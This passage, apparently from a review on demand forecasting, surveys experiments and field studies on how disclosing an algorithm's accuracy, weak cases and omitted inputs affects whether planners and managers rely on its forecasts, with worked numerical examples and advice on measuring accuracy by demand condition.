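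Knowing one's own accuracy seems to affect reliance most. The Osaka experiment is the best evidence because it varied that knowledge while keeping the stated figure the same. The speed-dating results also suggest this, although that analysis was exploratory and the workers learned both scores at once. Firms often publish the algorithm's accuracy without the planner's, so planners, like the students without practice, don't know how accurate they are themselves.

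The effect of letting people adjust a forecast is less certain. People who can enter any number can settle between two forecasts instead of deciding which is better, which might explain why the stated figure affected only the forced choice in Osaka. But the two tasks there used different graphs, and Tse and colleagues found no clear sign that students compromised when they could. An all-or-nothing choice can also make people look more averse to an algorithm than they are, since rejecting its forecast may only mean that they prefer their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people relied on an algorithm more when they could adjust its forecasts slightly, as most planners already can.

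Summaries seem to be safer than individual errors, but no experiment here isolates that difference. The speed-dating workers saw only a total and followed the model more, whereas people in the original aversion experiments saw individual errors and followed the algorithm less. Individual errors cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some Osaka students saw ten of the good algorithm's errors, alongside their own errors and both averages, and this did not reduce their reliance on it. Daschner suggests that a summary over many forecasts could stop people from overreacting to the latest one. Planners will see individual errors every week anyway, so the practical choice for a firm is whether to also show them their own average error and the algorithm's.

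Even those two averages would not have helped much in the nine-country experiment. The algorithm was better than the typical participant in seven countries, so an accurate summary would have supported relying on it, but participants needed to know which two forecasts to doubt.

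## Does it help to say where the algorithm fails or what it leaves out?

Telling people which kinds of cases an algorithm gets wrong improved their decisions in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others. There is stronger evidence for telling them which information the algorithm doesn't use, and it comes from a task about product demand. Either way, people benefit only if they can recognise the weak cases and know how to correct the algorithm's answer.

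### Accuracy figures for particular kinds of case

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested "behavior descriptions", short statements of how an AI system performs on a subgroup of cases. They recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each person one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images into ten types, or identifying ten species of bird. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers with behavior descriptions. The researchers later excluded 16 people, most of them for failing an attention check.

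The AI was a script that made planned mistakes. Each participant labelled 30 cases, ten of which came from two groups where the AI did badly.

| Group | Cases | AI's accuracy | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 20 | 95% | All reviews | All ten types | All ten species |
| Weak group 1 | 5 | 40% | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Two kinds of wren |
| Weak group 2 | 5 | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Two kinds of woodpecker |

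The researchers told everyone who had the AI's help that it was 90% accurate, although it got only 22 of the 30 cases right (73%). People in the third condition also saw a description beside each of the ten weak cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

People who saw the descriptions along with the AI's answers were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews than people who worked without the AI, and about 8 points more accurate on birds. On satellite images, the three conditions did not differ significantly. The gains on reviews and birds combine the effect of the descriptions with the effect of the AI's answers. The fairer comparison is with people who saw only the answers, and Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between these two groups on any task. With about 25 people in each condition, they could easily have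 missed a moderate effect.

The results for each group of cases suggest two ways that descriptions might help. First, people may correct the failures described to them. This happened with the woodpeckers, which people could tell apart without the AI. People who saw only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes and did worse than people with no AI, but those who also saw the descriptions did not do worse.

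Descriptions made a significant difference in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. On satellite images, people were about 90% accurate without help and noticed the AI's mistakes by themselves. On reviews, Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do with the warning. But a review is either genuine or fake, so reversing the AI's answer would have been right 60% of the time in one weak group and 80% in the other, compared with an average of 56% across all reviews for people working alone. If people miss this inference in a yes-or-no task, planners will need more than a warning that the algorithm "misses by 40% in promotions", which doesn't show whether to raise or lower the forecast.

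Descriptions may also help by leading people to rely more on the AI in cases without a warning. In the main group of reviews, people who saw only the AI's answers were about 14 points more accurate than people working alone, and people who also saw descriptions were about 21 points more accurate than those working alone. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI looks more dependable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups. For planners, this added reliance could matter more than correcting the algorithm where it fails, because most of the gain from knowing its accuracy by demand condition may come in steady weeks. But the researchers don't report the 7-point gap as significant, and on birds they found no significant difference in the main group between people with and without descriptions.

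The descriptions also gave some people a reason to doubt the inflated figure of 90%. A firm that already publishes an accurate overall figure might gain less from them.

The descriptions did not significantly change people's ratings of how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was, or how willing they were to use it again. Using the descriptions took practice. In the review task, people with descriptions started at about the same accuracy as people who saw only the AI's answers, then improved by about 0.6 points per review, or roughly 18 points over the 30 cases.

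### Teaching people when to follow the AI

Firms could also teach planners about an algorithm's weaknesses before they start using it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that produces such lessons from data. The researchers first record what people answer without the AI, and when they follow its advice before any training. The program then looks for groups of similar cases where people follow the AI too often or too rarely. A large language model describes each group and revises the description after seeing counterexamples, such as a case that fits the description but lies outside the group.

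In each lesson, the learner answers one case from the group and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read a rule, either to use or to ignore the AI in such cases, and see how accurate the AI and people are on them. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, which had 50 people in each experimental group, participants judged whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Some participants also saw live recommendations, which repeated the relevant rule beside a case. The table gives the share of correct answers.

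| Who decided | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI and live recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, a significant gain, and the result was better than either the person or the AI achieved alone. It is less clear how much of this gain came from the rules, because another group that had practice cases and feedback but no rules reached 80.4%. That was only 2.2 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

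The lessons did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the AI was already 20 points more accurate than people on these questions, and that its explanations often indicated when its answers were uncertain. Live recommendations without lessons may have made performance worse, but the 5-point drop was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

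Another detail of the traffic-light experiment bears directly on accuracy by demand condition. All participants, including those who had no lessons, first saw a card with the AI's overall accuracy, people's overall accuracy and the AI's accuracy for six kinds of photo. This is close to the table a firm might give its planners. People who had only the card did no better with the AI than without it. There was no group without the card, so the experiment can't show whether the card helped at all, but its categories were poor ones:

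| Kind of photo | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Daytime or overcast | 75% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |

The AI's accuracy varied widely with the number of traffic lights in a photo, but anyone who knew that number would not need the AI. In the categories that people could recognise in advance, accuracy was always close to the overall 78%. A firm would make the same mistake if it reported accuracy for "weeks of unusually high demand", since planners can identify those weeks only after the sales come in.

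Writing down where an algorithm fails is more reliable than expecting people to work it out. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants learned from selected examples and then had to describe where the AI went wrong. Only about half described it correctly. Those who did made better decisions afterwards, although they may have been the more attentive participants.

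Extra information can also improve results without making people more selective about which advice they follow. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Participants saw its overall advice, sometimes with separate advice for each type of input, an explanation, or both. They followed good advice or rejected bad advice in 61.8% of cases with overall advice alone and in 66.9% with both additions, still below the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI. They had become more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

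Describing where an algorithm fails probably helps most when the failures are unexpected. People tend to assume that an AI will fail on the tasks they find hard themselves. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI made errors on either hard or easy tasks, and suggests telling some participants about the error pattern in future work. In demand planning, the week after a promotion is a good candidate for such a warning because it looks ordinary but the forecast is often too high.

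### An algorithm that ignores half of the information

A warning about accuracy leaves the planner to work out what the algorithm has missed. A firm can instead say which information the algorithm uses. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested this with online participants who predicted demand for 20 products. Demand followed a formula with two features, A and B:

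demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B + random noise

The algorithm used only A, so B was the participants' private information. B was more useful to them for some products than for others. To illustrate with invented feature values, suppose B is usually 40. An algorithm that learns from past demand will include the effect of a typical B in its forecasts, even though B is not one of its inputs. For a product with A = 50, it forecasts 131 + 80 + 30 = 241.

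If B is 40 for this product, expected demand is 241, the same as the algorithm's forecast, so the participant can't improve the forecast by knowing B. If B is 120, expected demand is 131 + 80 + 90 = 301, and the algorithm's forecast is 60 too low. The participant should add 0.75 × (120 − 40) = 60.

Balakrishnan and colleagues hypothesised that people would instead follow naive advice weighting and give the algorithm the same weight for every product. If that weight is w and the person's own forecast is too high by e, the final forecast will differ from expected demand by

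(1 − w)e − w × 0.75 × (B − 40)

The first term is the share of the person's own error that remains in the final forecast, and the second is the share of B's effect that the final forecast leaves out. When B is 40, the second term is zero, so the person should accept the algorithm's forecast (w = 1). When B is 120, a high w leaves out most of a correction of 60. People who use a constant weight therefore rely on the algorithm too little for the first product and too much for the second product.

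Suppose a person's own forecasts are 20 too high for both products. The table compares several ways of using the algorithm and leaves out random noise.

| What the person does | Forecast when B = 40 (expected demand 241) | Forecast when B = 120 (expected demand 301) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the algorithm | 241 | 241 | 60 |
| Uses their own forecasts | 261 | 321 | 40 |
| Averages with a weight of 0.5 | 251 | 281 | 30 |
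| Follows the algorithm for the first product only | 241 | 321 | 20 |
| Starts from the algorithm and adds 70 for the unusual B | 241 | 311 | 10 |

Averaging has a lower total error than following either source throughout, so people who average can easily believe they are using the algorithm well.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people who faced both kinds of product gave the algorithm similar weight for each. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate that this raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

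Participants could see how far off the algorithm had been on each product, but they still failed to vary their weights enough. To learn from this feedback, they had to notice that the large errors came with unusual values of B. Random noise hid this pattern, because the algorithm sometimes did badly when B was normal and well when it was unusual. Nobody sorted the errors for the participants or gave them an average for each kind of product. The experiment therefore shows the limits of raw feedback. It did not test a table of accuracy by demand condition, which might have worked better because participants would not have had to find the pattern themselves.

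### Naming the inputs

In the second experiment, with 521 participants, telling people that the algorithm used only feature A reduced prediction error by 25%, but telling them how much training data the developers had used did not help.

The size of the training data may affect how much people trust an algorithm in general, but it gives them no reason to treat one product differently from another. If they know the inputs, they know to look at B themselves. Balakrishnan and colleagues got this improvement without explaining how the algorithm turned A into a forecast. A firm can therefore disclose an algorithm's inputs without taking on the separate and harder task of explaining how it works.

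Knowing which input an algorithm omits can also help planners decide whether to raise or lower its forecast, which they can't learn from an accuracy table. Suppose B is sometimes 120 and sometimes 0, and the forecast is 60 too low in the first case and 30 too high in the second. A planner who saw a table reporting an average miss of 45 for "products with an unusual B" would know to be careful, but not which way to move the forecast. A planner who knew that the algorithm ignores B could work out the direction each time.

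But telling planners that the algorithm ignores promotions doesn't tell them how much to correct its forecasts, and when planners in the four-company study raised forecasts, they often raised them too much. Before a promotion, planners would also benefit from knowing how much similar promotions raised sales in the past.

### Adjusting instead of averaging

People who know what an algorithm leaves out may still average its forecast with their own full forecast. In the third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to steer participants away from averaging and toward using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Prediction error fell by 34%. Because this was a separate experiment, the difference between 25% and 34% doesn't precisely measure what the extra step added.

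The last row of the earlier table shows why telling planners what the algorithm leaves out should help. Planners who make a full forecast have to estimate the effects of both A and B, and their errors about A make the result worse even though the algorithm handles A well. Planners who adjust the algorithm's forecast have to estimate only the effect of B. When B is normal, they change nothing and so add no error.

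In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) used a theoretical model to compare two ways of adding human judgment to an algorithm that makes the final forecast. The firm can ask people for a complete forecast or for a "private information adjustment", meaning how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for information it doesn't use. They proved that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because human judgments contain random error.

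A planner can answer that question only if they know what the algorithm already includes. Without an up-to-date list of inputs, they may count the same information twice, as planners at the European grocer did with discounts and weather.

### Would professional planners respond in the same way?

The grocer's double counting is the best reason to expect that the result on inputs will carry over to planners. The grocer's planners had years of experience and worked with real products, but they lacked the same fact that the participants lacked before the disclosure. Planners may also already know roughly how a cancelled contract or a competitor's closure affects sales, which gives them an advantage over participants who see an abstract "feature B".

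But real private information is messier than in the experiment, where B was a number with the same effect on every product. A planner may have only a sales manager's hunch that a customer is about to place a large order. Modern algorithms can also use hundreds of inputs, so a complete list of them might be less useful than a short list of what the algorithm leaves out.

An algorithm can also capture part of the effect of something it doesn't use. Suppose B is usually 40 for products with A = 50 but 60 for products with A = 90. For a product with A = 90, the algorithm will forecast 131 + 144 + 45 = 320, which already allows for a B of 60. A planner who compares that 60 with the overall average of 40 and adds 15 will make a correct forecast worse. The same thing happens when an algorithm has no data on the weather but uses last week's sales, which the weather affected. "The algorithm ignores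 the weather" is then true, but planners should adjust only for a change in the weather since last week.

Professionals seem prone to this kind of mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied radiologists who had an AI's predictions, in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. A planner who ignores the overlap between their own information and the algorithm's will tend to treat everything they know as new to the algorithm.

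Professionals also differ widely in how well they override algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. If planners vary as much, the same statement about an algorithm's limits could help those who have useful information and encourage the others to make more bad overrides. An experiment that reported only the average effect would not show this difference.

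Some researchers prefer dividing the work to asking professionals to combine their judgment with an algorithm's. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, it is best to assign most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests a similar division for the car-parts retailer whose merchants' overrides had reduced profit. Its buyers might use what they know about the market to choose which products to stock, while the algorithm decides how much stock each store receives. The buyers would then contribute their private information without having to judge, for each product, how much of it the algorithm already has.

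## What happened when working managers saw the algorithm's performance?

Most experiments on performance disclosure used students and online workers, who may not respond in the same way as people who order stock for a living. Lu, Luo and colleagues ran two field experiments with inventory managers for *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* (2022). The managers made better ordering decisions when they had information about an algorithm's performance, and unfavourable information helped more than favourable information.

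Two other studies of working managers are less direct. McKinley and colleagues analysed the retailer that switched to AI-based forecasts and also ran laboratory experiments. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied pricing at the Spanish fashion retailer Zara, where an algorithm recommends markdowns for clearance sales.

| Setting | What people learned | Sorted by demand condition? | Main outcome |
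|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory orders | How well or badly the algorithm had performed | The abstract mentions no sorting | Quality of the orders |
| Demand forecasts | The type of algorithm and how well it performed | Apparently not | Size of the adjustments |
| Clearance prices | Their own revenue results, later with last year's as a benchmark | By product group, but without the algorithm's accuracy | Share of recommended prices followed |

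The last column lists different kinds of outcomes. A manager can follow an algorithm more often but make worse decisions, or make better decisions on average without learning which recommendations to reject.

### Good and bad news about an ordering algorithm

The abstract of Lu and colleagues' paper gives the direction of each effect but not its size. It also doesn't name the company or include the messages' wording, so "negative information" could mean a high average error, a list of past mistakes or an unfavourable comparison with another method. The experiments are good evidence that disclosure can improve real orders, but a firm can't tell from the abstract whether the improvement would be worth the cost of producing the reports.

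Surprisingly, both kinds of information helped. If the managers had been following the algorithm too rarely, favourable information should have improved their orders by making them follow it more, and unfavourable information should have made the orders worse. If they had been following it too often, the opposite should have happened. A general rise in reliance after favourable information and a general fall after unfavourable information can't explain both results.

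Lu and colleagues identify two mechanisms, compliance and deliberation. Compliance is how far managers follow the recommendation, and deliberation is presumably how carefully they think about an order before placing it. Both could operate whether the news about the algorithm is good or bad. A manager might comply more when the firm admits the algorithm's weaknesses, because the admission makes the firm's other statements about it more believable. Any message about performance might also lead a manager to look harder at a recommendation they would otherwise have accepted or rejected out of habit.

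The two mechanisms have different implications for calibrated trust, as an invented example shows. A manager places 100 orders, 90 in ordinary weeks and 10 for promotions. The algorithm misses by 10 cases in ordinary weeks and by 60 for promotions, while the manager misses by 20 in both.

| What the manager does | Orders that follow the algorithm | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Follows it half the time in both conditions | 50 | 1,750 |
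| Follows it 80% of the time in both conditions | 80 | 1,600 |
| Follows it in 50 ordinary weeks and for no promotions | 50 | 1,500 |

In the second row, the manager complies more regardless of demand conditions, and orders still improve because ordinary weeks are so common. In the third, the manager complies no more than before but better chooses when to do so. An experiment that measured only order quality would show an improvement in both cases. Distinguishing them would require compliance rates for each demand condition.

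Evidence about mechanisms is also usually weaker than evidence about the main effect. An experimenter can randomly choose which managers receive information, but not which ones think hard about it. Managers who deliberate more may also be more experienced or have more time, and either could improve their orders.

### Why unfavourable information might help more

One possible reason is that overestimating an algorithm reduces accuracy more than underestimating it does. Suppose a manager's own errors have a standard deviation of 20 cases, and the manager believes the algorithm's errors are about the same size and unrelated to their own. The best weight on the algorithm is then 0.5. The table shows what the manager would gain from learning that the algorithm's errors are really half or twice as large.

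| Algorithm's true standard deviation | Squared error at a weight of 0.5 | Best weight | Squared error at the best weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 0.8 | 80 | 45 |
| 40 | 500 | 0.2 | 320 | 180 |

Telling managers that the algorithm performs poorly reduces squared error by four times as much, in absolute terms, as telling them it performs well. The reduction is 36% in both cases, but errors are larger to begin with when the algorithm performs poorly. This difference would matter most if managers initially overrated the algorithm. The abstract offers some support for that, at least for certain products, because it says managers rely most on the algorithm's recommendations when sales are low and uncertainty is high. Forecasting algorithms also tend to do badly when demand is sporadic.

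Lu and colleagues cite work that suggests other explanations. One source is prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. Managers might therefore pay more attention to a warning that the algorithm has caused stockouts than to a report that it has prevented them. Another is Finkelstein and Fishbach's *Tell me what I did wrong* (2012), on how experts seek and respond to negative feedback. That research concerns feedback on people's own performance, though, and managers may find it easier to hear that the software did badly than that they did.

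The paper also cites experiments on how people's trust changes when a robot teammate shows vulnerability. If showing vulnerability also builds trust in ordering software, unfavourable information could make managers more willing to follow its advice. Some laboratory experiments found the opposite effect, algorithm aversion, in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it err. Managers might react differently when the firm tells them about a large error, because they then know that somebody is checking, whereas finding it alone gives them reason to wonder what else is wrong.

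These explanations lead to different advice for firms whose managers already distrust the algorithm. If unfavourable information works by correcting an inflated opinion, it should not help these managers, or should even do harm. It should still help them if it works because candour makes the firm believable. A firm could test which explanation holds by asking managers how accurate they think the algorithm is before showing them its performance. It would also need a comparison group that gets an equally long message without performance information, since any message may prompt more careful orders for a while.

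### Which products and managers gained most

Lu and colleagues found that disclosure helped more for products with lower sales and higher uncertainty. Algorithms also tend to do worse on these products, because random variation is proportionally larger for slow sellers. But the finding doesn't show that managers saw separate figures for slow and fast sellers. Researchers can sort the results by product after the experiment even if every manager received the same overall information. Managers may have had more room for improvement on uncertain products, or thought harder about them once something drew their attention to the algorithm.

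If one overall message produced larger gains where the algorithm was least dependable, managers might already know roughly which products are hard to forecast and need only a reason to act on that knowledge. The car-parts managers who were barely more likely to override the model for new parts seem to have had some of this knowledge but made little use of it. If managers do have it, separate figures for different products would add less than the theory of weighting suggests. But if the messages in the field experiments distinguished between products, the same result would support giving separate figures.

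Disclosure also benefited low-performing managers more, so Lu and colleagues called it an "equalizer". *Yingda Lu*, a summary from UIC Business at Lu's university, refers instead to "less experienced managers". The two groups may overlap, but a firm deciding whom to inform first should go by past results rather than years of service, because the abstract reports the greater benefit for low performers.

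Weaker managers could gain more without becoming any more selective. Suppose the errors are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 20 for the algorithm, 20 for a stronger manager and 40 for a weaker one. After the disclosure, both managers raise the weight they give the algorithm from 0.3 to 0.5. The stronger manager's squared error falls from 232 to 200, while the weaker manager's falls from 820 to 500, a reduction ten times as large. The best weight for the weaker manager would be 0.8, so a report that also showed managers their own accuracy could help them further.

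Another risk in comparing strong and weak managers is regression to the mean. Someone who has an unusually bad season will probably do better in the next one, whatever they are told. A randomly chosen control group accounts for this, because its low performers should recover by chance just as much. A firm that sent the information to everyone and then looked at who had improved could easily mistake luck for an effect of the information.

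### When planners know that the forecast comes from AI

A planner usually knows what kind of system made a forecast, and this could change how they interpret its errors. McKinley and colleagues tested this idea using signalling theory, which describes how people use things they can observe to judge quality they can't observe directly, as employers use degrees to judge applicants. The two signals were the type of algorithm (AI or a traditional model) and its performance (low or improving).

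In two laboratory experiments, the algorithm's performance had a significant direct effect on how much people adjusted its forecasts, but the type of algorithm did not. People also reacted more strongly to low performance when the forecasts were labeled as coming from AI. As an invented example, people might change a traditional model's forecasts by 10% when it does well and 20% when it does badly, and an AI system's by 8% and 22%. The average adjustment is 15% for both, but the difference between good and bad performance is 14 percentage points for the AI system and 10 for the traditional model.

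The field data match the laboratory results on performance but not on the label. At the retailer, planners made significantly larger adjustments to the AI system's forecasts than to the old model's. The experiments are better evidence about the label, because an experimenter can present equally good forecasts under either name. The retailer changed its whole system, so the algorithm changed along with the label, and planners had to get used to unfamiliar forecasts. Any new system might have prompted larger adjustments for a while. McKinley and colleagues call this part of the study a quasi-natural experiment, meaning that the company's decision, rather than random assignment, created the comparison. The large sample reduces the role of chance but doesn't separate the label's effect from the effects of the other changes.

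The stronger reaction to AI errors appeared in both settings, so it is the most dependable finding about the AI label. McKinley and colleagues attribute it to violated expectations. They argue that people expect more from AI because they associate it with large data sources and complex methods, so they are more disappointed when it performs badly.

The stronger reaction to AI can make forecasts better or worse, depending on how large the adjustment should have been. Suppose forecasts are 20 cases too high, and a planner takes off 10 when they come from a traditional model and 15 when they come from AI. The larger adjustment is better because it leaves an error of 5 instead of 10. If the forecasts are only 12 too high, the larger adjustment is slightly worse because it leaves an error of 3 instead of 2. Equal errors call for equal corrections, so a planner who corrects the two systems by different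 amounts must be wrong about at least one of them, but we can't tell which from the size of the adjustments.

Planners at the retailer changed the forecasts less as the algorithm improved, so their reliance followed its capability over time, which is part of calibrated trust. A planner could do this without having the separate skill of relying on the algorithm in steady weeks and doubting it during promotions.

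For that second skill, Aloysius recommends training planners to step in only when they know of a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier strike, a weather event or a competitor's supply problems. The study didn't test this training.

### What Zara showed its pricing managers

Zara's managers received feedback on their own results, not on the algorithm's accuracy, and this feedback increased their adherence to the algorithm only after the company added a benchmark. The managers set clearance prices for whole countries. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed their decisions for 20 groups of women's clothing over seven sales campaigns, from winter 2010 to winter 2013.

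Before they had the algorithm, managers estimated how long the stock would last by dividing the remaining inventory by the current rate of sales. They usually cut the price if the stock would outlast the campaign. For example, 600 garments selling at 50 a week would last 12 weeks, so a manager with six weeks left would usually mark them down. Managers generally aimed to sell at least 90% of the initial stock.

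The algorithm instead used its demand forecasts to look for the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes remained unsold. If 60 of 100 garments would sell at €20 and all 100 at €11, charging €20 would bring in €1,200, compared with €1,100 at €11. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

Managers had the final say on prices, but Zara expected them to follow the algorithm's recommendations because their pay depended on revenue. In winter 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. They often cut prices that the algorithm recommended leaving unchanged. Where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock was expected to last raised the probability of an override by about 0.9 percentage points, which suggests that managers were still using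 the old rule.

When a manager changed a price, the system already showed an estimate of what the override would cost by recalculating its revenue forecast on the screen. But that forecast came from the same algorithm whose advice the manager was rejecting, so it could hardly persuade someone who doubted the algorithm.

In summer 2011 Zara added to the screen the revenue measure that the algorithm was maximising, which was clearance revenue so far divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. A manager who had taken €45,000 from stock worth €100,000 would see 45. In summer 2012 Zara added the same manager's figure for the same product group and week of the previous year, so that the manager could tell whether 45 was good.

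All managers got these changes at once, so there was no random control group. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca instead compared the change in adherence in franchise countries with the change in countries where Zara owned the stores. For example, if adherence rose by 12 points in franchise countries and 2 points in the others, the estimated effect would be 10 points. The first change to the screen had an estimated effect of 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The second had an estimated effect of 9.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

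The estimate may be too low because managers in the countries with Zara's own stores had asked for the changes and may have responded to them too. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* adds that these managers had begun to consider the revenue measure before it appeared on the screen. The estimate could also be too high, since franchise managers started almost 15 points behind and might have caught up anyway. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca call these results preliminary.

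They also divided managers into quarters by how often they had followed the algorithm before each change. The table shows the estimated effects for franchise managers, in percentage points.

| Earlier adherence | After the revenue measure | After the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +5.3 (not significant) | +15.3 |
| Second quarter | −1.5 (not significant) | +5.5 |
| Third quarter | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |
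| Highest quarter | −16.1 | −4.7 |

The benchmark seems to have helped most where adherence was lowest, but regression to the mean probably explains some of this. The first change had no detectable average effect, yet adherence also fell after it among the managers who had followed the algorithm most.

Managers couldn't tell from either number on the screen when the algorithm was reliable. Revenue also depends on the collection and the weather, so a manager could price well and still earn less than the year before. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) suggests comparing the results of the new decisions with those of decisions made the old way, which would be more informative.

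Adherence and revenue relative to initial stock were both higher overall in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. Clothes, customers and economic conditions also differed between the two winters, so the 2008 pilot is better evidence that following the algorithm increases revenue. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of its recommendations on average. Some overrides may have been justified, since managers occasionally knew about trends or special days that the algorithm didn't account for. The adherence rate doesn't distinguish these overrides from markdowns made only to clear the shelves.

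## How should a firm measure and present where its algorithm is reliable?

A firm can use ordinary sales records to work out where its algorithm is reliable, provided it saves every forecast before anyone changes it. Figures for rare conditions such as promotions need the most care because they are based on only a few weeks of data. Software can easily produce confidence scores and prediction intervals, but these have rarely improved decisions in experiments. A short table with a recommended action for each demand condition looks more promising, though the evidence for it is indirect.

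### What to save

Gilliland recommends keeping one record per item per week, with the software's forecast, the final forecast and actual sales. A firm with 100 items would collect 5,200 records in a year. The software's forecast is easy to lose, as happened at the drug company that Fildes and Goodwin studied.

To sort accuracy by demand condition, the firm also needs to record the condition, the date of the forecast, the version of the algorithm, and whether the item ran out of stock, since sales then understate demand. It could ask planners for their own forecast before they see the algorithm's, perhaps for one item in twenty. Otherwise it will know whether overrides helped but not how accurate planners are by themselves. In experiments, people made much better use of an algorithm's accuracy figure when they knew their own accuracy.

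### Choosing demand conditions

Planners have to be able to recognise a condition when they make the forecast, which may be weeks before the sale. They can recognise a promotion, for example, if it is already in the calendar. Ideally, software labels each condition by a fixed rule, such as treating a product as new if it has fewer than 26 weeks of sales. Some weeks will fit two rules, as when a new product goes on promotion, so the firm also has to decide which rule takes priority.

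A report should list a condition separately only if doing so would change what the planner does. If the algorithm beats planners by the same margin on tinned soup and tinned fruit, and has no bias on either, one line can cover both.

### Testing on later periods

An algorithm usually looks more accurate on the data used to fit it than on new data, so a fair test copies the way the firm uses the forecasts. If planners need forecasts two months ahead, the firm fits the algorithm to sales up to the end of March and forecasts May. It then adds April's sales, forecasts June, and so on. Each forecast may use only what the firm knew at the time. If marketing added a May promotion to the calendar in April, the forecast made at the end of March must leave it out. Forecasts saved during normal use already meet this requirement. A firm that has just replaced its algorithm has no saved forecasts from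 the new one, so it must run the test on old data.

For each condition, the firm then computes the mean absolute error and bias of the algorithm's forecast, the final forecast and a naive, no-change forecast. The no-change forecast's error shows how hard the condition is to forecast. An average miss of 35 cases is good if the no-change forecast misses by 60, and poor if it misses by 30.

Even where the no-change forecast is more accurate, Gilliland advises against simply adopting it. If 1,000 units sold in the last week of the year, it would forecast 1,000 a week for the new year, then drop to 100 if only 100 sold in the first week. A supply chain can't follow such swings, so a moving average or exponential smoothing may be a better replacement.

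An average can also hide large differences between items. Gilliland describes an analysis at the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, where the statistical forecast was on average five percentage points more accurate than the no-change forecast but considerably worse for many items. The algorithm may be poorly suited to some of those items, while for others it may have done worse that year only by chance.

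### How much can 12 promotions show?

Suppose the algorithm missed by an average of 35 cases over 12 promotion weeks, and the absolute errors had a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the average is 30 ÷ √12, or about 8.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 54. If the algorithm misses by an average of 10 cases in steady weeks, the firm can be fairly sure that the algorithm does worse in promotions, but it can't tell whether the average miss there is 20 or 50. Halving the standard error would take 48 promotion weeks.

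Even this calculation is optimistic if the 12 results came from one campaign in 12 stores. A campaign that does unexpectedly well in one store will probably do so in most of the others, so the results contain much less information than results from 12 separate campaigns would.

Comparing the algorithm with planners week by week gives a more precise answer, because a surprising week tends to make both forecasts worse, and subtracting one error from the other removes much of that shared variation. Suppose that over 12 weeks the final forecasts missed by 24 cases on average, 11 fewer than the algorithm, and the weekly difference between the two absolute errors had a standard deviation of 15. The standard error of the average difference is 15 ÷ √12, or 4.3, so the planners' advantage is probably real.

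A firm with too few weeks in one category can merge it with a similar one. It should first divide each error by the product's usual weekly sales, or the biggest sellers will dominate the result. Merging hides any real difference between the categories, though. A compromise is partial pooling, which moves a category's figure part of the way towards the average of a wider group. The weight on the category's own figure is

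variance of the categories' true averages ÷ (that variance + squared standard error)

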